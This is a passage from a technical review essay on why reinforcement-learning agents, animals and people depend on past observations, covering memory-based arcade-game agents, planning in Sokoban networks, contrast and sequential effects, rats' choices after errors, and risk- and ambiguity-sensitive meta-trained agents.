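The best move in noughts and crosses depends only on the marks on the board, so a player can ignore how the game reached its present position. If a trained network's moves in such a game still depend on earlier positions, there must be a reason other than inferring hidden information, since the board shows everything relevant to the choice.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, studied this with ten arcade-style games, each in a visible and a partly hidden version. The two versions have the same rules, rewards and moves, and differ only in what the screen shows. In the visible version of Battleship, the player sees the result of every shot so far. In the partly hidden version, the screen shows a result only for the square under the cursor, so the player must remember the other results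 or waste shots on squares it has already tried.

"Visible" here means that the current screen shows all the evidence the player has gathered, although the enemy ships are hidden in both versions. What the player should believe about the ships therefore depends only on this screen, not on the order of the earlier shots.

Wang and colleagues trained agents with seven kinds of memory, including a GRU, a transformer and a newer recurrent design called the linear recurrent unit (LRU). They trained each kind five times from different starting weights. The agents saw only the pixels and learned to estimate the return from each action. Each network also had a direct connection from the current image to the part that chooses actions, so it could learn to bypass its memory when memory didn't help.

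### Measuring the weight of old frames

To find out how much each past frame influences an agent, Wang and colleagues calculate how much its present estimates would change if the pixels of that frame changed slightly. For a game that has reached step n, the share of the influence that belongs to the frame at step t is

δ(t) = Σₐ ‖∂Q(n, a)/∂oₜ‖₁ / Σᵢ Σₐ ‖∂Q(n, a)/∂oᵢ‖₁

Q(n, a) is the agent's estimate at step n of the return from action a, and oₜ is the image at step t. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute sensitivities to all pixels in the image. The denominator is the sum of this quantity over every frame from the first to the current one, so the shares sum to 1. The *recall density* is the average of δ over many games, with time rescaled so that 0 is the start of the game and 1 is the current step.

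In a visible game, the current frame determines the best achievable return, so an ideal estimate would put all its weight on that frame. Wang and colleagues divided each game into thirds and found substantial weight on the first two thirds in every game and for every kind of memory. They call this *value smearing*, and they also found it in agents trained with two other learning algorithms, one of which adjusts the policy directly.

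Old frames can account for a large share of the total sensitivity even if no single old frame matters much. Suppose a game has lasted 30 steps, and the network's sensitivity is 10 to the current frame and 0.5 to each of the 29 earlier frames. The first 20 frames together account for 10/24.5, or 41%, of the total, although the sensitivity to each is only a twentieth of that to the current frame. The measure also counts sensitivity to pixel changes that could never occur in the game. It therefore shows that a network has failed to ignore the past, but not how often the past changes what the agent does.

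Redundancy during training could produce such sensitivity. Suppose a counter on the screen shows the same number in two successive frames throughout training. A network can take the number from the current frame, the previous one, or an average of the two, and its estimates will be equally accurate, so training on these games does not favor the current frame. Wang and colleagues similarly suspect that the networks have fitted the particular sequences of events produced by the networks' own play.

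An agent could be correct to give the past some weight when it estimates its future score. If its later moves depend on its memory, its past helps to predict that score. But Wang and colleagues also trained an agent to predict only its immediate reward in CartPole, a game in which the player balances a pole on a moving cart. Old frames still influenced the estimates, even though the immediate reward doesn't depend on later moves. So the effect of memory on later moves can't fully explain the reliance on the past.

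### One bad frame

Wang and colleagues then tested whether old frames could change an agent's choices. They recorded games, added noise to one frame, and ran the recordings through the network again. The later frames stayed the same, so any later change in the agent's preferences had to come through its memory. They compared each action's estimated return with the average over all actions, to ignore shifts that raise or lower all the estimates together.

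In CartPole, noise in one frame could still change the LRU agent's preferred action 50 and 100 steps later. Wang and colleagues call this *recurrent state contamination*, because a trace of the noisy frame persists in the memory state.

A noisy image is also unfamiliar to the layers that process images, so the fault could begin there. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore shuffled the first few frames of each recording without adding noise, so that only their order was unusual. The agents' preferences still changed in Battleship and Minesweeper with the LRU, and in CartPole with a transformer, which has no recurrent memory state to contaminate.

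Wang and colleagues conclude that even one unfamiliar observation can be disastrous for a policy. They show with examples that a single frame can have a lasting effect, but they don't report how often the agent's actions change or how much reward it loses as a result. When a pole is nearly upright, pushing the cart left may be almost as good as pushing it right, so a slight disturbance can flip the preferred action with little loss of reward. Letting the agent play on after the bad frame and recording its final score would show how serious the problem is.

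### What memory does to the score

To separate the effects of memory from those of missing information, Wang and colleagues define two differences in return. The *Observability Gap* is a memory agent's return in the visible game minus the same kind of agent's return in the partly hidden one. The *Memory Bias* is the return of an agent with memory minus that of an agent without memory, both in the visible game. Averaged over all the games, the Memory Bias was negative for every kind of memory.

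The two measures can distinguish memory designs that have nearly the same average return. In the partly hidden games, the Gated DeltaNet averaged 0.469 and the MinGRU 0.471. The Gated DeltaNet's Observability Gap was smaller by 0.090, which suggests that it was better at reconstructing the missing information, but its Memory Bias was worse by 0.091.

Results vary more from game to game than the averages suggest. The table gives mean returns for the LRU, which had the best overall return of the seven, and for the network without memory.

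| Game and level | No memory, visible | LRU, visible | LRU, partly hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, easy | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Battleship, hard | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Minesweeper, hard | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Navigator, hard | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| NoisyPole, hard | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Tetris, easy | −0.23 | −0.99 | −0.99 |

Over all 30 combinations of visible game and difficulty, the LRU's mean return is about 0.04 lower than the memoryless network's. Without Tetris, the LRU is about 0.02 ahead, so its memory does not generally lower returns in visible games. Some of the other designs did much worse. On the hardest level of Navigator, the transformer scored −0.49, while the memoryless network scored 0.94.

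In Battleship, the LRU agents did better when the screen showed only one past result than when it showed all of them. The fully visible game was evidently harder for these networks to learn, though it can't be harder to play well, because a player who sees every result can do anything that a player who sees only one can do.

Memory can also help in a game that doesn't require it. The clearest case in the table is NoisyPole, a version of CartPole with random disturbances. If the disturbances affect the picture, earlier frames may contain useful information even in the nominally visible version. But Wang and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which adding memory improved performance in fully observed tasks. As a simpler explanation, they suggest that the extra parameters in a network with memory may let it represent a better policy, whether or not it remembers anything useful.

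Wang and colleagues suggest that value smearing may be one cause of the lower scores, but they say this is difficult to prove. A network with memory is also harder to train, which could lower its score even if it learned to ignore old frames.

### Why this is not yet a goal about the past

In the visible games, the reward depends only on the present state and the agent's action, so training never rewarded the agents for giving weight to the route they took to a position. In the coffee task, the reward did depend on the route.

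A low score alone can't settle the question, because an agent pursuing some other goal would also earn less of the reward that the designer measures. How the agent depends on the past is more informative. A goal about the past should concern a particular kind of event, such as visiting one place before another, and the agent should sometimes act to bring such events about. Wang and colleagues found a diffuse sensitivity to old frames, including to noise that no goal learned in training could have been about. It appeared with every kind of memory and in every game, though the games reward quite different things. This sensitivity is more likely a by-product of how these networks learn than the result of ten unrelated goals about the past.

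The experiment also differs from the revealed-state test because Wang and colleagues trained separate agents on the visible and partly hidden versions. Comparing the two groups shows what networks learn from each version of a game, but not what an agent trained on the partly hidden version would do if the missing information were revealed.

Separate training does have the advantage that an agent trained only on the visible version has seen the full display at every step, so its reliance on old frames can't be due to an unfamiliar screen.

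The games would make a proper revealed-state test fairly easy. Both versions use the same image format and actions, so one agent can learn both, and the program can switch between them mid-game. An experimenter could train a Battleship agent on both versions, let it begin a partly hidden game, and then reveal all the results. If the agent used its memory only to record past shots, it should then choose the same next move regardless of the order of those shots, whenever one move is clearly best.

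### Memory as a workspace

A network might depend on the past in a visible game because its computation is limited, as well as because of noise or redundancy. Mathematically, the belief state contains enough information for optimal action, but an agent may not be able to work out the best action in the time available. Someone looking at a printed maze has all the information needed to solve it, but still has to trace a route, and would be foolish to start again from the entrance at every step. An agent with limited computation per move can likewise use its memory to keep unfinished work.

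Researchers have found this kind of memory in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes, so a single careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The whole board is visible and nothing happens at random.

In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on such puzzles using only reward, with no built-in model of the game or planning procedure. It solved them better than more specialised designs and showed many of the outward signs of planning. Later studies mostly use a version with three recurrent layers, which runs three times before each move. Each layer's memory is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for every square, and carries over from one move to the next.

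Behaviour that looks like planning could still come from a large collection of rules of thumb. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* tested this by using simple linear decoders to predict, from the numbers at each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The decoders predicted both far better from the network's memory than from the picture of the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the decoded plans became more accurate, although the board had not changed.

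The researchers also changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, then added patterns representing the long route to the agent's memory. When the routes were for the agent, it took the long one and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. With random patterns of similar size, it did so in 28% to 34%. When the routes were for a box, the figures were 56% to 81% with the decoded patterns and 4% to 32% with random ones. The stored plans therefore influence what the agent does, though changing the plans for boxes worked less reliably.

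In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) repeated this kind of experiment on standard puzzles, many of them difficult. Their decoder predicted the direction of box moves with over 90% accuracy up to 50 steps in advance. Changing the stored direction for a box made the box go the intended way in 49% of cases on average. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. They attribute some failures to the network's tendency to avoid pushing a box where it would get stuck. Changing the stored direction for the agent itself worked in only 7% of cases on average.

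When the researchers stopped imposing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed that instead. This helps to distinguish using plans to solve the puzzle from having a goal about the past, because an agent that valued sticking to its original plan would have carried on with the bad one.

### The same board, a different move

The recurrent Sokoban player sometimes walks in a small circle, returns to its square without touching a box, and then makes a different move from the one it made there before. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the agent does this to gain time for computation, even though it loses 0.1 points with each step.

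They examined 13,702 of these loops, most of which began within the first five steps of a puzzle, when a bad push can do the most harm. On hard puzzles, they compared each step inside a loop with a step from another game at the same point in time. The decoded plans were worse at the start of a loop, with an accuracy score of 51% compared with 68%, but then improved faster, by 0.96 percentage points per step compared with 0.60.

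The correlation could arise because hard positions cause both poor plans and aimless movement. To test this, the researchers gave the network six extra steps of computation at the start by showing it the same board repeatedly without carrying out its moves. About 75% of the early loops disappeared. In another test, when the agent was about to begin a loop, they instead gave it as many extra steps of computation as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it would have taken after the loop for at least 30 steps.

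Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks with the option of standing still. As the penalty for standing still fell, the agents paused more and looped less, while the total number of steps spent on loops and pauses stayed roughly constant. Some loops remained, which the researchers take as a sign that a small fraction of loops are accidental.

The loops reveal a weakness in the same-belief test. The board is identical before and after a loop, and the agent has gained no new evidence, but it makes a different move. The test correctly implies that something other than evidence influences the choice, but that influence is an unfinished calculation, and the agent's goal can still depend entirely on the state of the puzzle. The revealed-state test doesn't help because nothing is hidden. A better control is to give the agent extra time after each history before recording its choice. If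 the difference came from unfinished calculations, it should shrink as both approach an answer.

### Erasing what carries over

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) located the plans more precisely. Each of the three layers has 32 *channels*, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In 30 of the 96 channels, a high number at a square means the agent or a box will later move from there in a particular direction. Another 29 channels combine information about two or more directions. One can read much of the plan directly from these 59 channels, without a separate decoder.

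The network builds its plans one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and the agent and backwards from the targets. At obstacles, it writes negative numbers, which spread back along the blocked route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace it. Some channels hold near-term moves and others hold later ones, so the network can store plans for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions at different times.

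To measure how much the agent needs the plans it carries over, the researchers set the previous values of the 59 plan channels to zero at each step and let the network recompute them from the current board. The share of puzzles it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced the share by 10.5%. Because the first group is larger, they also erased random sets of 37 plan channels, and the share still fell by 41.3%. The network could see the whole board throughout, so it lost work it had already done. The main analysis covers one trained network, but the researchers found the same kinds of channels and the same method of extending plans in four others.

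Researchers disagree about whether this process counts as search, meaning the comparison of several complete or partial plans to choose the best. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* describes the process as similar to a search in both directions at once. The 2024 study found no sign that the network assigns a value to each competing plan, and its researchers concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search explicitly. Under either description, the memory holds results that the agent uses later. However, recurrent memory isn't essential for planning in Sokoban, because there is also evidence of planning in a network that has no such memory and computes each move afresh.

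A workspace of this kind would also raise the recall density. If an agent makes a plan from the first frame and follows it for 30 steps, its later estimates will be sensitive to that frame, and Wang and colleagues' measure will assign weight to an observation that an ideal player could ignore. Some of what they call smearing could therefore come from the agent usefully storing earlier plans or deductions, especially in games such as Minesweeper, where players make long chains of deductions. This explanation is less likely for CartPole, where the agent that predicted only its immediate reward had nothing to plan.

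Erasing the carried-over memory, as in the Sokoban study, could help distinguish the two explanations in the arcade games. If an agent uses memory as a workspace, it should play worse without it, especially in positions that require many steps of reasoning. If old frames have only a stray influence, erasing their traces should do little harm and might even help. The memory state after erasure would have to stay close to those that occurred in training, though, because an unfamiliar state can itself disrupt an agent's choices.

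## Contrast effects and choices after errors in animals and networks

In laboratory experiments in the 1940s, rats that were used to large meals ran more slowly along a passage to reach a small meal than rats that had only ever received small ones. Psychologists call this a *contrast effect*. According to the University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past*, it also occurs in bees, starlings and various mammals, including newborn babies. Conversely, animals whose conditions suddenly improve work harder than those that have had rich conditions all along.

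*A System Computational Model of Implicit Emotional Learning* describes how rats that switched from a 32% sucrose solution to a 4% solution began fewer bouts of licking than rats that had always had 4%.

This looks like disappointment. Perhaps the rat values a meal by comparing it with earlier ones, so the same meal is worth less after a better one. Its goal would then be history-dependent. But earlier meals may also be evidence about later ones.

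### Poor days after rich ones

John McNamara, Tim Fawcett and Alasdair Houston (2013) explored the second possibility with a mathematical model of an animal that doesn't know how its environment tends to change. Fawcett explains in the University of Bristol account that an animal used to rich conditions treats a sudden decline as temporary and rests until it passes. An animal used to poor conditions expects them to continue, so it can't risk resting.

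A simpler example than theirs shows the reasoning. Suppose every day is either rich or poor, and an animal can see which. It lives in one of two kinds of region but doesn't know which. In a mostly rich region, a rich day is followed by a poor one with probability 0.1, and a poor day is followed by a rich one with probability 0.5. In a mostly poor region, these two probabilities are swapped. The animal initially considers the two kinds of region equally likely, and the first day gives it no evidence either way.

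One animal has ten rich days and then a poor one. This run has probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.039, in a mostly rich region and 0.5¹⁰, or 0.001, in a mostly poor one. The animal should be 97.5% sure that its region is mostly rich, and it should put the probability of a rich day tomorrow at 0.49. A second animal that has eleven poor days in a row should be almost certain that its region is mostly poor, and it should put the probability of a rich day tomorrow at 0.10.

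Both animals now face the same poor day and need one meal by tomorrow evening. Foraging today carries a penalty of 4 units for effort and danger. Waiting carries a penalty of 1 if tomorrow is rich and 6 if it is poor, because the animal will then be hungry and slow. The expected penalty for waiting is 3.55 for the first animal and 5.49 for the second, so the first should rest and the second should forage. The animals face the same penalties, and neither cares about the past for its own sake.

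Earlier days improve the animals' forecast only because the animals are unsure which kind of region they are in. If they knew, they could forecast from the kind of region and today's conditions alone. A revealed-state test would give each kind of region its own scent and let the animals learn what the scents mean. The contrast effect should then disappear, unless the animals value meals by comparison with earlier ones.

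In this example, the effect should also end by the sixth poor day in a row, when the first animal's forecast of a rich day has fallen to 0.37. Waiting is the better choice only when the forecast is above 0.4, so the animal should now forage. A lasting reluctance to work would be hard to explain as inference, at least with these switching probabilities.

*A System Computational Model of Implicit Emotional Learning* attributes contrast effects to emotion, since an unexpected drop in reward is unpleasant. This explanation and the forecasting explanation can both be true. Evolution may have favoured disappointment because past conditions usually help to predict future ones, and an animal may now feel it even when the past predicts nothing. A goal that arose because it helped with forecasting would still be a goal about the past, and only something like the scent test could reveal it.

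*Composition of simple computational tasks captures the inductive biases of animals* (Hocker, Constantinople and Savin, 2024) describes a related effect in rats and trained networks. Both wait longer for the same reward in a block of poor trials than in a block of rich ones, although nothing signals the type of block. Inference can also explain this, because an agent that believes it is in a rich block has more to gain by giving up and starting a new trial.

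### Order matters when the world may change

People also respond to patterns that occur by chance. Yu and Cohen (2008), in *Sequential effects*, analysed an experiment in which people pressed one button for a small "o" and another for a large "O". The order was random, but people responded fastest when a letter continued a run and slowest when it broke one. Similarly, after a series of alternating letters, they responded faster to another switch than to a repetition.

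Yu and Cohen compared two ideal learners. Both try to estimate γ, the probability that the next letter repeats the last one. The first assumes that γ is unknown but fixed. The second assumes that, from one trial to the next, γ stays the same with probability α and otherwise takes a new random value from a prior p₀. Before each trial, the second learner therefore mixes its old belief with the prior:

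p(γₜ = γ | past) = α p(γₜ₋₁ = γ | past) + (1 − α) p₀(γ)

It then updates on the new letter by Bayes' rule. The mixing step makes older evidence count for less. If the prior is uniform and α is 0.77, the two learners make these forecasts of a repetition:

| Last three trials, oldest first | γ fixed | γ may change |
|---|---|---|
| repeat, repeat, alternate | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| alternate, repeat, repeat | 0.60 | 0.62 |

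The first learner ignores the order of events, like an ideal player of a bandit with fixed payout rates. The second gives recent events more weight, like a Tiger player who knows that the tiger can move. Its sensitivity to order therefore doesn't show that it has stopped tracking beliefs.

As evidence accumulates, the learner that treats γ as fixed should settle on a value for it and respond less and less to short runs, while the other learner should keep responding to them. The observed effect was as strong in the last 720 trials as in the first 840, which counts against the first learner.

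It is weaker evidence for the other learner, because Yu and Cohen estimated α from the behaviour they were explaining. Each past trial influenced people's performance about 0.57 times as much as the trial after it, which implied an α of 0.77. A person with this belief would expect γ to change about every four trials. They also tilted the prior towards repetitions to account for people responding slightly faster to them.

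A simple running average that gradually forgets old trials makes nearly the same forecasts as exact inference, and Yu and Cohen found that it fitted the reaction times slightly better. They see it as a plausible way for neurons to approximate exact inference. But the same average would produce the same reaction times in someone with no belief about change. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* offers another explanation, that people are sensitive to recent events because they save mental resources by holding less precise beliefs.

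Yu and Cohen also showed that a learner can adjust α from experience, using only the sequence of repetitions and alternations. In a random sequence, this adjustment should eventually weaken the response to runs, since runs don't help predict the next trial. In the experiment, people's response to runs didn't weaken over 1,560 trials, so they either adjusted very slowly or didn't adjust at all.

### What rats ignore after an error

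Hermoso-Mendizabal, Hyafil and colleagues (2020), in *Response outcomes gate the impact of expectations on perceptual decisions*, gave ten rats a task in which recent trials were informative about the correct side. The rats heard a mixture of a high tone and a low tone and had to go to the left or right port, depending on which tone was louder on average. A correct choice earned water, and a wrong one brought a light and a five-second time-out. The correct side was the same as on the previous trial with probability 0.7 in some blocks of 200 trials and 0.2 in the others.

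After correct choices, the rats tended to repeat their last choice in the first kind of block and to switch sides in the second. These tendencies grew over about five to ten consecutive correct repetitions or alternations. A simple preference for repetition can't explain them, because they reversed with the type of block. The rats' expectations affected their accuracy less as the sounds became easier to tell apart, and a correct expectation gave no benefit with the clearest sounds. This is roughly what a revealed-state test should show if the rats were using the past as evidence.

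After a single error, the tendency almost disappeared, no matter how long the preceding run was. It returned after the next correct choice, so the rats had not forgotten what kind of block they were in. Shortening the time-out made no difference, which is further evidence against forgetting. Surprise alone was not enough to cause the change either, since the tendency remained after a correct but unexpected choice.

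The rats' behaviour after errors fails the same-belief test. Suppose two rats are equally sure that they are in a repeating block. One has just gone right and received water, and the other has just gone left and received a time-out. Both have learned that the correct side was right, so both should expect it to be right again with a probability of about 0.7. But only the first rat leans towards the right. The second ignores information that would help it, which hurts its performance most when the sounds are hard to judge.

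The rats chose correctly on 76% of trials after a correct choice and on 72% after an error. Hermoso-Mendizabal and colleagues link this difference to the missing expectation, though lapses in attention may also cause several errors in a row.

### Networks trained with two options or more

Molano-Mazon, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *RNNs develop history biases in an expectation-guided two-alternative forced choice task*, trained 217 recurrent networks of 16 units on a version of the rats' task with repetition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Early in training, every network ignored recent history after an error, as the rats did. Later, about half of them learned to use errors by reversing their expectation, so that after a wrong choice in a repeating block they favoured the other side. Most of the rest kept the rats' strategy to the end of training.

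Networks were more likely to learn the reversal if they were larger or if they received their previous reward as an input. Molano-Mazon and colleagues therefore suggested that ignoring history after errors is an easier solution, and that rats may settle for it because they lack computing capacity or time.

Molano-Mazón, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Recurrent networks endowed with structural priors explain suboptimal animal behavior*, proposed a different reason. In nature, an animal usually has more than two options. After a success it knows which option was right, but after a failure it knows only that the one it chose was wrong. Suppose the correct option stays the same with probability 0.7 and otherwise moves to one of the others at random. The next table gives the chance that the agent's best guess is correct before it receives new evidence, assuming it learned about the last trial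 only from the outcome.

| Number of options | After a correct choice | After an error | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

Errors and successes are equally informative when there are two options, but with eight, an agent loses almost nothing by ignoring its expectation after an error. An agent shaped by an environment with many options might therefore also ignore its expectation after errors in a laboratory task where that is a mistake.

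Molano-Mazón and colleagues tested this by training networks in different ways. Networks trained only on the two-option task used recent trials after both correct choices and errors, and did better than the rats. Networks first trained on a task with more than two options ignored recent trials after errors, as the rats did. The pre-trained networks' memory still represented the sequence accurately after an error, so a decoder would have found the right belief there, but their dynamics changed so that this information temporarily stopped influencing the choice.

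### Choosing the prior afterwards

Any sequence effect can be made to look rational by choosing the right prior. Suppose a psychologist records the forecast a person makes after every possible history, then describes an imaginary world in which each event occurs with the probability the person gave it. A learner who was certain of living in that world would make the same forecasts. Someone who expects tails after three heads and someone who expects a fourth head can both be perfect Bayesians in this sense, so the claim that some prior explains their behaviour is compatible with any forecasts they might make.

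A prior explains behaviour better when it is set independently of that behaviour. In the network experiments, the training tasks set the prior. Molano-Mazón and colleagues' hypothesis would have failed if the networks pre-trained with several options had kept using their expectations after errors. The difference between the two groups of networks is good evidence that this kind of training can produce the rats' pattern.

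It is weaker evidence that rats acquired the pattern in the same way, although Katzner and Busse (2023) wrote in a commentary that the study had revealed structural priors in animals. The researchers already knew how rats behave after errors when they proposed the richer environment, and about half of the 2019 networks reached the same behaviour without pre-training. An undated talk abstract by Molano describes a third route to this behaviour, in which networks with severely restricted connections behaved like the rats, while less restricted ones came closer to the best strategy. These networks could also represent the type of block regardless of the last outcome, so finding an intact but unused expectation in a rat's brain might not settle which explanation is right.

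Mice also seem to treat success and failure differently. *Flexible inference of learning rules from de novo learning data using neural networks* (2025) estimated how mice changed their strategy from trial to trial over several weeks of learning, and found unequal changes after correct and wrong choices. This makes the asymmetry seem less likely to be specific to one experiment, but either limited capacity or a prior from nature could produce it.

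The rats completed an average of about 56,000 trials each, all with two options. That much evidence should have corrected a mistaken initial belief about the number of options. A prior that lasts this long is probably built into how the animal processes errors. In that case, it is a by-product of the animal's past, or its species' past, and the animal is no longer inferring it.

Experimenters could also fix the priors in the other cases. They could expose people to sequences in which γ changes at a known rate and use Yu and Cohen's equations to predict how quickly the influence of old trials should fade before measuring it. If people exposed to fast and slow changes kept forgetting at the same rate, that would be evidence against the belief account. To test McNamara and colleagues' explanation, they could raise animals under known patterns of rich and poor days. The contrast effect should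 be weak in animals that have learned that earlier days don't help predict later ones.

An experiment could raise some rats with two options and others with many, then give both groups the same two-option task. If only the second group ignored its expectations after errors, early experience would be the likely cause. If both groups did, the prior might still come from evolution, but testing that would first require measuring how many options wild rats face and how much they can learn from their errors.

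## Risk attitudes produced by training experience

A Bayes-optimal agent chooses only by average return, so it has no preference between a certain 50 points and a 5% chance of 1,000. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) point out in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* that most people would take the certain 50. In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) trained some agents with memory to avoid such gambles and others to seek them, mainly by changing the experience the agents learned from. The cautious agents therefore learned their caution from training experience, but it is unclear whether they learned a belief about the world or a dislike of uncertainty.

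### Risk and ambiguity

Economists distinguish *risk*, where the outcome is uncertain but the probabilities are known, as with a roulette wheel, from *ambiguity*, where the probabilities are unknown. Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrate the difference with two transparent boxes of ten coloured marbles. A player picks a box and receives a payoff that depends on the colour of a marble drawn from it at random.

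The choice has four versions. In the first, the left box pays −0.4 on average and the right box pays 0.4, with equal variance. In the other three, the left box pays 0 for certain. The right box holds a fair gamble between +1 and −1 in the second version, ten blue marbles of unknown value in the third, and a mixture of blue marbles and marbles of known value in the fourth.

| Player | Known, unequal averages | Fair gamble | All payoffs unknown | Some payoffs unknown |
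|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises average payoff, no prior for blue | right | indifferent | undefined | undefined |
| Risk-averse, no prior for blue | right | left | undefined | undefined |
| Maximises average payoff, with a prior | right | indifferent | indifferent | indifferent |
| Risk-averse, with a prior | right | left | left | left |
| Ambiguity-averse, neutral about risk | right | indifferent | left | left |

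The prior in the table makes each blue marble equally likely to be worth −1, 0 or 1. The ambiguity-averse player has several priors. It calculates a box's average payoff under each and uses the lowest.

The economist Daniel Ellsberg argued that a single pessimistic prior can't replace a set of priors. Suppose someone avoids a box of red and green marbles in unknown proportions because red loses and they expect mostly red. If the experimenter swaps the payoffs so that red wins, the same belief should make the box attractive. Ellsberg argued that people avoid the box both times. A set of priors can explain this if people judge the box by its lowest average payoff under any of them, because a different prior gives the lowest average after the swap.

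### Outcomes that lean against the agent

In ordinary meta-training, action a leads to outcome o with a fixed probability T(o | a). To produce sensitivity to risk, Grau-Moya and colleagues made the probabilities depend on the agent's own estimate V(o) of how good each outcome is:

ρ(o | a) = T(o | a) × e^(βV(o)) / Z

Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If β is negative, outcomes that the agent values become rarer, as if an opponent could read its hopes and work against them. If β is positive, they become more common. The agent still learns in the usual way, so its valuation of an action approaches the average over the outcomes it now experiences:

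Q(a) = Σₒ ρ(o | a) V(o)

This average turns out to depend on the variance. Z is the sum of T(o | a) × e^(βV(o)) over all outcomes, and the derivative of log Z with respect to β is exactly Q(a). Differentiating once more gives the average of V² minus the square of the average of V, which is the variance of V under the altered probabilities. At β = 0 these are the ordinary probabilities. Q(a) therefore starts at the ordinary average and initially changes with β at a rate equal to the ordinary variance:

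Q(a) ≈ average + β × variance

For a fair gamble between +1 and −1 with β = −0.5, the weight on winning is e^(−0.5), or 0.61, and the weight on losing is e^(0.5), or 1.65. The reweighted chance of winning falls to 0.61/2.26, or about 0.27, so the gamble is worth 0.27 − 0.73, or about −0.46. The original gamble has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so the approximation gives −0.5. At β = −1, the exact value is −0.76 and the approximation gives −1. The approximation keeps falling as β becomes more negative, but the exact value cannot fall below the worst outcome.

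### The urn experiments

The agents were LSTM networks that learned the values of actions. At each training step, the program drew ten outcomes using the ordinary probabilities, then picked one of them with weights e^(βV). Grau-Moya and colleagues had first tried picking the best or worst of two draws, but this made the agents' behaviour too extreme. Under that rule, a tiny difference in value has as much effect as a large one.

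The agents chose between two urns of ten marbles each, in which red was worth −1, white 0 and green +1. During training, all the marbles in the left urn were the same colour, and those in the right urn were a random mixture. In the tests, the left urn held only white marbles, and the right urn held each of the 66 possible mixtures in turn. The researchers tested five agents for each value of β, with 100 different orderings of every mixture.

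When the agents could see the contents of both urns, those trained with β = −1 mostly chose the certain urn. Agents trained with higher β chose the risky urn more often, and the difference was greatest for mixtures with highly variable payoffs. The formula predicts this pattern. At β = −1, a mixture is worth more than 0 only if green × e^(−1) exceeds red × e, so the green marbles must outnumber the red by more than 7.4 to 1. Only 12 of the 66 mixtures meet this condition, while 30 have more green marbles than red.

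Agents trained with β = 0 were close to risk-neutral. The researchers suspect that the slight deviation came from noise in training or from reinforcement learning's tendency to overestimate values.

In another experiment, the agents saw only the marbles they drew and made 20 choices in a row. Agents with β of 0 or below always began with the certain urn. A single draw from that urn reveals its entire contents, so starting there is a good way to gather information as well as a possible sign of caution. The agents' choices settled after about eight steps.

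### Learning what disagreement means

For ambiguity, Grau-Moya and colleagues needed a signal that something was unfamiliar, so they separately trained 20 networks on urns with red, white and green marbles. Training pushes all 20 towards the same values for such urns, but their values can differ for urns with colours that were not in the training set.

Another network, the top policy, made the final choice. Its input was the average and spread of the 20 value estimates for each urn, but not the marbles themselves. The researchers kept the 20 networks fixed and trained the top policy on urns that could also contain blue marbles, worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 depending on the training run. They then tested the whole system with yellow marbles, which none of the networks had been trained on.

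The 20 estimates spread out more as the number of yellow marbles grew. Top policies increasingly avoided urns with yellow marbles if they had learned that blue marbles lose, and increasingly chose those urns if they had learned that blue marbles win. The pattern also appeared when the agents had to draw marbles to discover an urn's contents.

The effect appeared again in a room where the agent walked around collecting marbles and could see two squares in each direction. The unfamiliar marbles in this test were grey. Agents that had good experiences with blue marbles picked up more grey ones while still avoiding red. Agents that had bad experiences with blue marbles left more grey ones behind and collected slightly fewer green ones, because they had more squares to walk around.

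An agent could produce these results without disliking ambiguity. While the top policy was learning, disagreement among the 20 networks meant that an urn contained blue marbles. If blue marbles lose a point, an agent that cares only about its average return should avoid urns on which the networks disagree, because the disagreement is evidence of a loss. On this explanation, the test with yellow marbles shows that the agent extends what it learned about one unfamiliar colour to another.

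Ellsberg's swap probably would not help here, although it normally would. We could teach the 20 networks, using only familiar marbles, that a switch reverses every payoff, and then offer the system a yellow urn with the switch on. An agent that expects yellow marbles to lose should now want them. But the top policy would probably avoid the urn whether the switch was on or off, as Ellsberg's subjects would, because it sees only the networks' estimates and cannot tell that the switch has changed what a large spread means.

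### Pessimism or caution

The agents trained on altered outcomes raise a similar problem. They may correctly believe that outcomes in their training world responded to their expectations, and still value only the average outcome. Alternatively, their attitude to risk may have changed.

A pessimist and a cautious player would both turn down the fair gamble for a certain 0. The pessimist cares only about the average but thinks the chance of winning is 0.27, and so values the gamble at −0.46. The cautious player knows the chance is 0.5 but subtracts half the variance from the average, and so values it at −0.5.

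The 66 mixtures in the urn tests can't distinguish between the two possibilities either. Suppose a cautious player knows the true proportions and gives a payoff x the utility 1 − e^(−γx), so that each extra point matters less than the one before. This player prefers a mixture to the white urn if green × (1 − e^(−γ)) exceeds red × (e^γ − 1), which simplifies to green > red × e^γ. For a pessimist trained with a negative β, the condition is green > red × e^(−2β). If γ = −2β, the two players make the same choice for every mixture.

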